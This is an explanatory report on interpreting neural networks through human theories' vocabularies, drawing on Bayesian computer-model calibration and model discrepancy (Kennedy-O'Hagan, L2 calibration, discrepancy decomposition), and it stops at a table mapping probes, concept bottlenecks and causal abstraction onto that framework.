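# Explaining neural networks in a human theory's vocabulary when the theory is wrong

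## What does it mean to explain a network in a human theory's terms?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but they don't write the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an answer, and in most cases nobody knows those steps. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover them. Much of this research borrows terms from existing human theories, such as a clinician's grades for a diseased retina, a linguist's parts of speech, or a physicist's positions and velocities. A researcher looks inside the network for something that varies with the grade or the velocity, and offers the match as an explanation. In this report, the *reference theory* is the theory that supplies the terms, and its *vocabulary*, or *ontology*,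 is the set of variables it uses.

To explain a network, researchers look at its *activations*, the numbers its units compute for each input. A layer of four thousand units turns a photograph or a sentence into a list of four thousand numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last list is the output. Anyone who has the network can read all of these numbers exactly and overwrite any of them while it runs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this access to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Access alone doesn't explain the network's behaviour, because the numbers don't show which combinations of them matter or what those combinations stand for.

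### From activations to variables

Researchers mostly use three methods to connect a network's activations with a theory's variables. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from the activations, using inputs labelled with that variable's value. A *concept bottleneck* is a network built to predict human-named concepts first and then compute its answer from those concepts alone. In a *causal abstraction* test, the researcher writes down a simple causal model, pairs each of its variables with a part of the network, makes matching changes to the model and the network, and checks whether their outputs agree. The glossary in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a mapping from low-level variables to higher-level ones that preserves the causal relationships.

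Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. It receives camera pictures of a living room and sends commands to the motors. The human theory is a floor plan on which the robot occupies a point. All three methods could use this plan, but someone must draw it before any of them can start. To train a probe, someone marks the robot's true position on the plan for a few thousand pictures, and the probe learns to predict the mark from the network's activations. A bottleneck version of the network must first output a position on the plan and then steer from that position alone. For a causal abstraction test, the researcher runs the network with the robot beside the sofa, replaces the activations thought to encode position with those from a run in which the robot stood at the door, and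 checks whether the motors now do what the plan predicts for a robot at the door.

Li and colleagues put the arrangement into symbols. Let *w* be a state of the world (the real room), α the process that turns it into input data (the camera), and *f*₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. On the human side, φ takes the same state *w* to a point in a simplified model (the robot's place on the plan). The network contains that model if there is a function *g* from activations to the plan such that, for every state *w*,

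*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

Without a further condition, the equation would be trivial to satisfy, since one could pick any *g* and define φ to match it. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to be simple. For *g*, this means something like a linear function or the reading of a single unit. For φ, in real-world cases, it usually means that a person can understand it. They concede that this class of functions is vague and that human labellers often stand in for a definition. One of their cases is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. There *g* reads off that unit, and φ is a human labeller's verdict on the review. The reference theory is part of φ, which researchers must choose before they can test the equation.

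In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude that probes can find only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to label. Concept bottlenecks have a similar limit, because it may be impossible to list all the relevant concepts at the design stage.

Researchers can also start by breaking the network into parts and then ask what each part does. This reduces their dependence on human theory but does not remove it. A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for this, splits activations into many candidate features without needing labels. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that using one assumes that features are active only rarely and combine linearly. A person then names each feature based on what activates it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the label "borzoi detector" as an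 example and warn that such labels may reflect the labeller's choices and that several mechanisms can fit the same observed causal relationships.

### How a reference theory can be wrong

A theory can lack a variable that the network uses. Suppose the floor plan shows walls, furniture and the robot's position but no floor coverings, and the controller slows down on carpet. The robot's position may predict some of the slowing, because the carpet lies in one part of the room, but the plan has no term for the cause. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on real image classifiers that recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it up. A zoologist's account of fish would include fins, scales and body shape and would rightly leave out fingers, although these classifiers use them.

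A theory can also include the right variable but draw its boundaries in the wrong place. The plan might divide the floor into kitchen and dining room at the doorway, while the controller changes its behaviour two metres further on, where the light from the window begins. In a real example, *Asking without Telling* (2020) compared linguists' labels with categories that emerged from the activations of two language models, ELMo and BERT. Both models tended to split the core semantic roles, which record who did what to whom, into many finer ones. This mismatch is minor if each finer category falls wholly inside one of the linguists' categories, because merging the finer ones then recovers the linguists' variable. If the boundaries cross, as they do in the kitchen example, no merging will recover one variable from the other.

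Finally, a theory may have the right variables but the wrong relation between them. Suppose the theory includes the robot's speed and its distance from the wall, and has the robot turn at twenty centimetres whatever its speed, but the controller turns earlier when the robot is moving fast. Probes for speed and distance could both succeed perfectly, since a probe checks only whether a variable is readable. A concept bottleneck takes its variables from the theory but learns the rule from data, so the mistaken rule need not harm it. A causal abstraction test could expose the mistake because it compares outputs.

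These faults overlap. For example, if someone adds a variable for light to the floor plan, the misplaced border in the kitchen counts as a missing variable instead. In practice, the faults differ in whether the repair is a new variable, a new border or a new rule.

### Do human and machine concepts coincide?

The more a network's concepts differ from people's, the more often we should expect missing variables and misplaced borders. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the two differ at many levels. They draw machine and human concepts as two overlapping sets, and suspect that even the concepts in the overlap don't match exactly. For example, a machine's concept of sentiment or good code may differ slightly from a person's. They therefore want new words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts and for human concepts that people want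 to teach machines. Calling the unit in the review network a "sentiment neuron" invites people to assume that it tracks sentiment as they understand it, while a new word would leave that open.

They assume that networks and people use different concepts, though they illustrate this with games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and by their account nobody has understood the general idea behind the move. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The chess result is the better evidence. It shows that a network can use concepts the human vocabulary lacks, but it also shows that people can learn them.

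Hewitt and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that existing words are enough. They grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but say the description would be long and cumbersome, without the brevity that lets "house" combine into "houseboat". That concession leaves them with a narrower claim than their title's, namely that existing words are clumsy, not that they are useless. Another objection is that larger models will close the gap. They reply that superhuman systems will probably widen it. This assumes that better performance comes from different concepts, but a chess program can also win by calculating more deeply with familiar ones.

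Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later compared new words with existing ones in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added new words to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained only the numbers that represent each word. Seven of the words stood for simple qualities of an answer, such as brevity, flattery or wrongness. On average a new word closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then had the model describe each word in English and put the description in the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap, so existing words did nearly as well as new ones for these concepts. But the researchers had chosen concepts that already had plain English names, so the result is a poor guide to concepts that have none.

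In the same experiment, the model offered "lack" as one synonym for its "single-sentence" neologism. When the team asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. An English word can therefore have a consistent effect on models that no English speaker would guess, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of familiar labels for a network's variables.

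Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish unfamiliar machine concepts, which people can learn with effort or a good explanation, from *alien concepts*. Alien concepts, if there are any, matter to the network's computation but can't be effectively translated into human terms. Interpretability can handle many unfamiliar concepts, but it might fail altogether on a network that relied heavily on alien ones. The field therefore depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity, given enough time, tools and good explanations. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true. They also leave the complexity class undefined and give no measure for "most", so no experiment could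 yet refute either form. They argue only that without at least the weak form, there is no good reason why the search for human explanations should succeed.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue by counting that a network has room for alien concepts. A distinction among a network's internal states sorts them into two groups, and *N* possible states can be sorted in 2^*N* ways. There are only 2^*n* descriptions of *n* binary symbols, so nearly every sorting needs a description about as long as the list of states. (If there are infinitely many states, there are more sortings than finite descriptions.) The arithmetic is sound, but almost all of these sortings are arbitrary, and no network would use them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is a question for experiment whether training ever produces a useful one that people cannot describe. Their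 point about the existing evidence is stronger. Probes and similar methods need human labels, so they find familiar concepts whether or not the network also contains others, and a long record of such finds is weak evidence that networks contain little else.

A theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supports the optimistic side. It concerns two agents who predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Split the observations into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and suppose that each agent's hidden variable accounts for everything that links the parts, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once its value is known. The first agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whichever such variable he uses, exactly when *X*₁ alone determines her variable's value and *X*₂ alone does too. The condition is sufficient because a value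 that both parts reveal links them, and his variable must account for every link. It is necessary because he could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his hidden variable, so hers must be a function of each.

Temperature meets the condition because either of two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine it, and nothing else connects the portions. A retinal grade that depends on the single worst lesion would not, because the grade can't be determined from the half of the retina without that lesion. The theorem allows small errors in these conditions, but it requires both agents to make the same predictions about the observations. The predictions of a mistaken theory and a well-trained network generally differ, so the guarantee tends not to apply where the theory is wrong.

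Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a few examples, researchers keep finding human-interpretable structure in networks, and Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks come to represent data alike as they grow more capable (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). This last claim is now disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces much of the reported overall similarity to two artefacts. The chance level of similarity varies with a network's width, and picking the best match among many layers inflates the score. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained after correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for picking the best layer can itself make the overall similarity vanish, so the question is still open. These studies also compare networks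 only with other networks, and Pierucci and colleagues observe that two networks could share a distinction that no person has.

Nobody has shown whether trained networks rely on concepts beyond human reach. Well before reaching that question, a researcher with one theory and one network has to work out what is at fault when the two fit poorly. Suppose the probe for the vacuum cleaner's position is right only seven times in ten. The researcher may have labelled too few pictures or chosen too simple a probe. The floor plan may draw borders that the controller does not use, or it may be out of date about the room itself. Or the plan may be sound and the network may have learned the room badly. Any of these could produce the same score. Statisticians who fit computer models to physical systems face a similar ambiguity. They use the term *model discrepancy* for the misfit that remains even when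 a model's parameters have their true values.

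## How does computer-model calibration separate a wrong parameter from a wrong model?

Engineers use computer models, or *simulators*, to study physical systems that are slow, costly or dangerous to test. A simulator often needs inputs that nobody can measure. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, give the example of spot welding, in which two electrodes press sheets of metal together and pass a current through them until the metal between them melts. The engineer sets the load and the current and measures the size of the weld. The simulator also needs the electrical resistance where the sheets touch, which the engineer can't measure. *Calibration* here means estimating such unknown inputs by comparing the simulator's output with observations of the real system. (In machine learning the same word usually refers to whether a classifier's stated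 probabilities match how often it is right.)

If the simulated weld is larger than the real one, the engineer may have given the simulator the wrong resistance, or the simulator's equations may be wrong, perhaps because they ignore some of the heat that escapes into the electrodes. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, lists error in the inputs and error in the model's structure as separate sources of uncertainty. The two are hard to tell apart because a change in the resistance can make up for the missing heat loss. The simulator then fits well, but with a resistance that the real metal doesn't have.

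### The Kennedy-O'Hagan equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, gave the error in structure a term of its own. In its usual simplified form, their equation is

*z*ᵢ = η(*x*ᵢ, θ) + δ(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here *z*ᵢ is one observation of the real system, and *x*ᵢ stands for the conditions that the experimenter set for it, such as the load and the current. The function η is the simulator, and θ stands for its unknown inputs, the *calibration parameters*. The term εᵢ is measurement noise. The term δ(*x*) is the model discrepancy, the misfit left over at the true θ. Noise averages out if the experimenter repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Discrepancy does not, because it is a fixed function of *x*. (Kennedy and O'Hagan also multiply η by an unknown constant, which Tuo and Wu treat as one more calibration parameter.)

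Different fields use different names for δ. Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, a review of heart-cell models, list seven alternatives, including model inadequacy, misspecification and structural error. Many researchers leave δ out and treat the simulator as if it would match reality exactly once θ was right. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, calls this a major flaw in a very common approach.

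How much this matters depends on what the parameters are for. A *physical parameter*, such as the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat in a climate model, has a meaning outside the simulator, so it has a true value that a scientist may want to know. Modellers adjust a *tuning parameter*, which has no such meaning, to make the output fit, so its "true" value is whichever value fits best. O'Hagan considers discrepancy important but easy to handle if θ is a tuning parameter and the modeller only wants predictions within the range of conditions already observed. It is much harder to handle when the modeller wants the true value of a physical parameter or predictions outside that range.

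### What happens when the model leaves out friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied these difficulties with an example simple enough to work by hand. A machine turns an amount of effort *x* into an amount of work. The theory is that work equals β*x*, where β is the rate of conversion, a physical parameter with a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and its output is

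ζ(*x*) = 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*).

At an effort of 1, the machine delivers 0.62 units of work where the theory predicts 0.65, and at an effort of 4, it delivers 2.17 where the theory predicts 2.60. The parameter still has a clear meaning in the real machine, because 0.65 is the slope of the true curve at *x* = 0, where friction vanishes.

O'Hagan fitted the straight line β*x*, without δ, to noisy observations for three ranges of effort and several sample sizes. The table gives his estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

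| Number of observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The values in the bottom row follow from the way least squares works. The method picks the β that minimises the sum of (*z*ᵢ − β*x*ᵢ)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

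β̂ = Σ*x*ᵢ*z*ᵢ / Σ*x*ᵢ².

Let *e*(*x*) = 0.65/(1 + 0.05*x*) be the machine's actual efficiency at effort *x*, so that each observation is *x*ᵢ*e*(*x*ᵢ) plus noise. Substituting this into the formula gives

β̂ = Σ*x*ᵢ²*e*(*x*ᵢ) / Σ*x*ᵢ² + Σ*x*ᵢεᵢ / Σ*x*ᵢ².

The noise term shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. What remains is an average of the machine's efficiency, in which each effort counts in proportion to its square. For observations spread evenly between *a* and *b*, the sums become integrals:

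β̂ → ∫*x*²*e*(*x*) d*x* / ∫*x*² d*x*, both taken from *a* to *b*.

The integral of *x*²/(1 + 0.05*x*) is 10*x*² − 400*x* + 8000 ln(1 + 0.05*x*). Between 0.1 and 2 this is 2.4811, and the integral of *x*² is 2.6663, so the estimate settles at 0.65 × 2.4811/2.6663 = 0.605. The same calculation gives 0.566 for the range from 0.1 to 4 (O'Hagan's 0.565 seems to be truncated rather than rounded) and 0.529 for the range from 2 to 6. These are roughly the machine's efficiencies at efforts of 1.5, 3 and 4.6, which are above the midpoints of their ranges because larger efforts get more weight in the fit. Each estimate correctly describes how the machine performs somewhere in its range, but none is the frictionless rate that β stands for.

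More data therefore leaves the estimate more standard deviations from the true value. With 11 observations between 0.1 and 4, the true value lies about three standard deviations from the estimate. With 91, it lies between six and seven away, because the estimate has hardly moved while its standard deviation has shrunk. For observations between 2 and 6, the distance grows from five standard deviations to seventeen. Only one estimate, 0.656, was close to the true value. It came from 31 observations on the lowest range and was close by luck, since the estimate fell back to 0.611 when the sample grew.

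The *residuals*, the differences between the observations and the fitted line, give only a weak sign of the mistake. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals after calibration vary smoothly with the experimental conditions, or when the model leaves out physics known to matter. Over efforts from 0.1 to 4, the residuals do have a pattern, with the real machine doing slightly better than the fitted line up to about 3 and slightly worse beyond it. But the gap never exceeds 0.1, on outputs of up to 2.2, and O'Hagan says that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature even in this trivial example. Testing the fitted line on fresh observations from the same range would not help much either, because the line predicts them almost as well. Lei and colleagues distinguish the conditions under which a modeller calibrates, validates and uses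 a model, and a test reveals more if the validation conditions differ from the calibration conditions. Even a clear pattern in the residuals would show only that the straight line is wrong, not that β is 0.65.

In O'Hagan's other example, which has two parameters, an object placed in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator's temperature curve is θ₁*t* exp(−θ₂*t*), and the real curve is 10*t*(1 + *t*²/10)^(−1.5). The true value of θ₁, the initial heating rate, is 10, the real curve's slope at the start. The true value of θ₂, the cooling rate, is harder to define because the real object does not cool exponentially. O'Hagan chose 0.413 by matching the proportional rate of cooling at each curve's inflection point. Matching the curves at another point would give a different "true" value. When a theory is wrong, some of its parameters may have no true value until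 somebody chooses a definition.

With 91 observations at times from 0.1 to 1, the estimate of the heating rate θ₁ was 10.57, close to the truth, but the fitted model predicted a peak temperature of 19.4, when the real peak is 12.2. Observations at times from 0.4 to 4 gave a much better prediction of the peak, 11.9, but a worse estimate of θ₁, 12.77, with a standard deviation of only 0.19.

### Adding the discrepancy as a Gaussian process

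Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is Bayesian. Before looking at the data, the researcher states how probable the different possibilities are (the *prior*), then uses the data to update these probabilities (giving the *posterior*). The prior for θ only needs to be a distribution over numbers, but the prior for δ must be a distribution over functions, because the shape of the discrepancy is unknown. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a *Gaussian process* as the prior for δ.

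*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) defines a Gaussian process as a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a covariance function specify it completely. For δ, the mean is usually zero everywhere. The covariance function determines how strongly the values at two points vary together, and a common choice is σ² exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/ℓ²). Here σ is the typical size of the discrepancy, and ℓ, the *length scale*, is roughly how far *x* must change before the discrepancy can become quite different.

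A single data point illustrates the effect of this prior. If the researcher knows that δ equals *r* at the point *x*₁, the updated distribution of δ(*x*) has mean *cr* and variance σ²(1 − *c*²), where *c* = exp(−(*x* − *x*₁)²/ℓ²). Close to *x*₁, *c* is nearly 1, so δ is almost certainly close to *r*. Three length scales away, *c* is about 0.0001, so the distribution is almost the same as the prior, with mean zero and variance σ².

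When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added such a δ to the simple machine, the posterior distribution of β became much broader and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as the data increased. This removed the false confidence, but the posterior still missed the true value of 0.65. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, quote average estimates from that study of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. Both are further from 0.65 than the estimate of 0.566 obtained by ignoring the discrepancy.

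### Why the data cannot separate θ from δ

The reason is that θ is not *identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data would not fix it to a single value. Unlimited data would reveal the real curve ζ(*x*) exactly, within the range of the observations. But whatever value of θ one picks, the function

δ(*x*) = ζ(*x*) − η(*x*, θ)

makes up the difference perfectly. At an effort of 4, for example, the machine delivers 2.17 units of work. That is 2.60 minus 0.43 if β is 0.65, 2.20 minus 0.03 if β is 0.55, and 1.60 plus 0.57 if β is 0.40. The same is true at every other effort. The observations determine the sum of model and discrepancy, and every way of dividing that sum fits them equally well.

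O'Hagan distinguishes this from *equifinality*, a more familiar problem in which different parameter values give almost the same output because the simulator has redundant parameters. The simple machine has only one parameter, and each value gives a different line, so the ambiguity appears only when δ is added.

The data can't distinguish between the divisions, so the result depends on the prior. A Gaussian process with mean zero gives more probability to small, smooth discrepancies than to large ones. With β at 0.55, the discrepancy stays within about 0.1 of zero over the range from 0 to 4, whereas with the true β it falls to −0.43, so the prior favours the wrong value. The prior also gives positive and negative discrepancies equal probability, although friction can only reduce the machine's output. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan describe the parameter and the discrepancy as confounded, and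 conclude that only meaningful prior information can separate them.

Including a discrepancy term δ sometimes helps calibration recover the right parameter. In a teaching example in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), the true parameter is 0 and the true discrepancy is a constant 11. A method that looked for a single best value moved the parameter away from 0 and the estimated discrepancy towards zero. Bayesian calibration with an explicit discrepancy term, helped by additional simulation data, put most of the probability near the true parameter. The paper notes that the example relies on a high correlation that may be optimistic in practice. The example is a reason to include δ, but success still depends on how well the assumptions about δ suit the case.

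To predict within the range of the data, the modeller needs only the sum of η and δ, which the observations do determine. O'Hagan found that predictions for the machine at an effort of 1.5 were accurate and improved with more data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved more generally that, for simulators that run quickly and a widely used family of covariance functions, the worst prediction error over all permitted values of θ shrinks to zero as the observations fill the range. Accurate predictions within that range are therefore no evidence that θ is correct.

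The Gaussian process is of little use outside the observed range. Its mean returns to zero within a few length scales of the last observation, so the prediction reverts to the calibrated simulator's, with a wide margin of error. More observations between 0 and 4 barely improve the prediction for an effort of 6. O'Hagan found the margin wide enough at 6, but warned that predictions get worse at larger efforts.

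Knowing the true parameter would not solve this by itself. At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0 units of work. The straight line with the true β of 0.65 predicts 3.9, and the line with the wrong value of 0.566 predicts 3.4. The wrong value gives the better prediction because it includes some of the friction. To extrapolate well with the true parameter, a modeller must also know how the discrepancy behaves outside the data.

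### Using what is known about friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then gave the Gaussian process some information about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and to have zero slope there, and they required its slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. In symbols,

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0.

In Li and Xiong's table, the average estimate of β rose to 0.641 with 31 observations and was 0.638 with 61, so most of the bias was gone.

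The condition on the slope at zero is important for estimating β. The slope of the real curve at any point is β + δ′(*x*), so if δ′(0) is zero, β must equal the slope of the real curve at zero effort, which observations close to zero can reveal. Without this condition, any change in β could be offset by an opposite change in δ′(0). The two inequalities rule out discrepancies that add to the machine's output where friction should reduce it. All of these constraints came from knowing that the theory leaves out friction and that friction matters less when the machine does less, not from the observations.

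Li and Xiong object that conditions on the derivatives of δ are hard to obtain in practice. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, course notes from a training programme in nuclear physics, similarly notes that researchers can seldom specify that accurately where a theory holds. In the programme's exercise *The ball-drop model*, students estimate the strength of gravity from a ball that falls from a 60-metre tower, using a theory without air resistance. To recover gravity reliably, they need a better-informed discrepancy, with a Gaussian process whose behaviour changes during the fall. This makes physical sense because air resistance is negligible when the ball starts to move and grows as it speeds up.

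mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, describes δ as a convenient tool for representing an extremely complex difference and says that δ has no true value. This view is reasonable when prediction is the only goal, but it is harder to maintain when θ is a physical parameter, because the true value of θ and the real curve together determine δ.

### Defining the parameter as the best fit

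Some statisticians avoid the need for prior knowledge by changing what they set out to estimate. Tuo and Wu accept that the true θ can't be estimated, and define the target of calibration as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality on average:

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫(ζ(*x*) − η(*x*, θ))² d*x*.

This is *L₂ calibration*, after the mathematical name for that measure of distance. It assumes that a single value of θ gives the minimum, in which case unlimited data identify that value. Tuo and Wu justify choosing θ* because it gives the smallest expected squared error when the simulator is used to predict under conditions drawn evenly from the range. They also proved that a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method does not in general converge to θ*. That version minimises a different measure of the misfit, which depends on the covariance function chosen for δ, so misfits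 of the same average size can count differently depending on their shape.

For the simple machine, minimising the integral gives exactly the weighted average derived above, so θ*, the L₂ value, is 0.605, 0.566 or 0.529, depending on the range. A researcher who ignored discrepancy altogether would get the same values, but here they are claimed only to give the best fit. An estimate of 0.566 is wrong as the frictionless rate of conversion but correctly identifies the straight line that fits best between 0.1 and 4. That is enough for a tuning parameter, but the L₂ value of a physical parameter need not be the true one, as Li and Xiong (2026) stress in their review of these methods, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. It can also change when the experimenter changes the range, even though the machine stays the same.

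Plumlee proposed another remedy in 2017, which keeps δ as a Gaussian process but restricts its shape. As Li and Xiong describe it, the discrepancy must be *orthogonal* to the gradient of the simulator, meaning that

∫δ(*x*) · ∂η(*x*, θ)/∂θ d*x* = 0.

The gradient shows how the output changes when θ changes slightly. The condition keeps δ from containing such a change, so any part of the misfit that a small adjustment of θ could remove is attributed to θ. This greatly reduces the confounding. However, setting the derivative of the L₂ distance to zero gives the same equation, so the condition amounts to assuming that the best-fitting value is the true one. In the simple machine the gradient is *x*, and the condition becomes ∫*x*δ(*x*) d*x* = 0. The real discrepancy is negative at every effort above zero, so this integral is negative and the assumption is false. With enough data the method would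 settle near the L₂ value of 0.566. Its advantages over plain L₂ calibration are an explicit discrepancy and a measure of uncertainty.

### Splitting the discrepancy in two

Li and Xiong's 2022 paper takes a different route, the *discrepancy decomposition*. It starts from the gap between reality and the simulator at any value of θ, whether or not that value is the true one. If θ_p is the true physical value, the paper writes the gap as

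ζ(*x*) − η(*x*, θ) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)(θ − θ_p).

The function *a*(*x*) is the *intrinsic discrepancy*, which remains even when θ is right, so it is what Kennedy and O'Hagan's δ was meant to capture. The other term is the *parametric discrepancy*, which comes from using the wrong θ and is zero when θ equals θ_p. The equation keeps only the first-order terms in θ, so it is exact if the simulator's output is linear in θ and approximate otherwise.

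The modeller can easily learn the function *b*(*x*) by running the simulator at many values of θ. For the simple machine, it is −*x*. But knowing *b*(*x*) is not enough to find θ_p, because a change in *a*(*x*) can still offset a change in the assumed θ_p. Li and Xiong therefore add the assumption that the integral of *a*(*x*) over some range equals a constant *c*, which the modeller must fix beforehand. Suppose two candidate values of θ_p both fit the data. Their intrinsic discrepancies must then differ by *b*(*x*) times the difference between the candidates. Since both discrepancies integrate to *c*, the integral of this product must be zero. If *b*(*x*) does not integrate to zero over the same range, the two candidates must be equal, so θ_p is identifiable.

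A model with several physical parameters needs one such assumption for each, on different parts of the range. Li and Xiong show that the method fails if *c* is left unknown, and they point out that different assumptions define θ_p differently. They set *c* to zero by default, which assumes that the simulator, given the true θ, overestimates as much as it underestimates.

They compared several methods on the simple machine, with efforts from 0.2 to 4. The table gives the L₂ value, which they calculated directly, and the other methods' average estimates from 31 observations.

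| What the method assumes about the discrepancy | Estimate of β (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|
| Nothing; β is defined as the L₂ value | 0.566 |
| Gaussian process with mean zero | 0.535 |
| Gaussian process with the conditions from friction | 0.641 |
| Intrinsic discrepancy averages zero from 0.2 to 4 | 0.574 |
| Intrinsic discrepancy averages zero from 0.2 to 1 | 0.629 |
| Intrinsic discrepancy integrates to −0.6035 from 0.2 to 4 | 0.650 |

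The default assumption helps very little, raising the estimate only from 0.566 to 0.574. If ζ(*x*) − β*x* integrates to zero, β equals the integral of ζ(*x*) divided by the integral of *x*. This is again an average of the machine's efficiency, but with each effort weighted by *x* instead of *x*², so high efforts, where friction is worst, count somewhat less.

Averaging only over efforts up to 1 does much better, because friction is slight there. It uses the same knowledge as Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan did, that the theory is most accurate at low effort, but in a cruder and more convenient form. The constant −0.6035 gives a perfect answer, but Li and Xiong call it an oracle constraint because calculating it requires already knowing that β is 0.65. They found the same pattern with a falling ball and a theory that ignores air resistance. The true value of gravity was 10 in their units. The L₂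 value was 7.41, the default assumption gave 7.76, and assuming that the theory was accurate on average in the first half of the fall gave 8.94.

The first-order approximation can also fail. In the 2026 paper, Xiong and a different Li tested the decomposition on simulators whose output was an increasingly curved function of θ, with a true parameter value of 1. In the mildest case, the decomposition had a typical error of about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for L₂ calibration and 0.11 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. In the most curved case, its error was 0.19, while both older methods were off by only about 0.02.

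Their remedy is a Bayesian version with an extra term for the curvature, which did best at every level. In another test, with a true parameter of 2.5 and 61 observations, its typical error was 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the original decomposition and 0.80 for L₂ calibration. But the intrinsic discrepancy in that test was sin(2π*x*) + cos(π*x*)/3, which averages exactly zero over the range of the data, so the default assumption was true. The test therefore can't show how the method does when the assumption is false, as it is for the simple machine.

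They also report that recovering the true parameter improved predictions outside the range of the data. The choice of example helped here too, because this intrinsic discrepancy never exceeds 4/3 in size, however far one extrapolates. In the simple machine, by contrast, friction grows with effort, and the true β gives a worse prediction than the wrong one at an effort of 6. An application to the mirrors used in chip-making is better evidence, because the researchers did not invent the physical system. The method predicted how the mirrors respond to temperatures well above those in the calibration data, and was far more accurate than existing methods.

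Some modellers use history matching, which rules out parameter values that fit implausibly badly instead of producing a single estimate. Others can change the experiment. If the owner of the simple machine ran it only at efforts between 0.1 and 0.5, even a straight line fitted with no discrepancy term would settle at 0.638, about as close to the true value as the best realistic method in the table. But small efforts produce small outputs, so noise of the same size matters more, and the owner would need nearly fourteen times as many observations to match the precision of running the machine from 0.1 to 2. The owner would also have to know beforehand that the theory holds at low effort.

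## What are the parameter and the discrepancy when the system explained is a network?

Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation carries over to interpretability if the network takes the place of the physical system and the reference theory takes the place of the simulator. It becomes

*n*(*x*) = η(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*).

Here *x* is an input, *n*(*x*) is what the network does with it, and η(*x*, θ) is what the theory predicts the network will do. The parameter θ is whatever the researcher adjusts to connect the theory to the network. The discrepancy δ is the misfit that no permitted setting of θ removes. We can drop the noise term because a network, unlike a spot welder, gives the same result every time it runs on the same input.

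| Method | What the researcher compares | Fitted parameter θ | Discrepancy δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The theory's label for an input, and the probe's reading of the activations | The probe's weights | What the best permitted probe still gets wrong |
| Concept bottleneck | The required answer, and the answer computed from the theory's concepts | The concept predictor and the layer that turns concepts into an answer | What the concepts leave unexplained, however well the network predicts them |
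| Causal abstraction | The outputs of the network and of the causal model after matching changes | The *alignment map*, which says which part of the activations stands for which variable | The disagreements that remain under the best permitted map |

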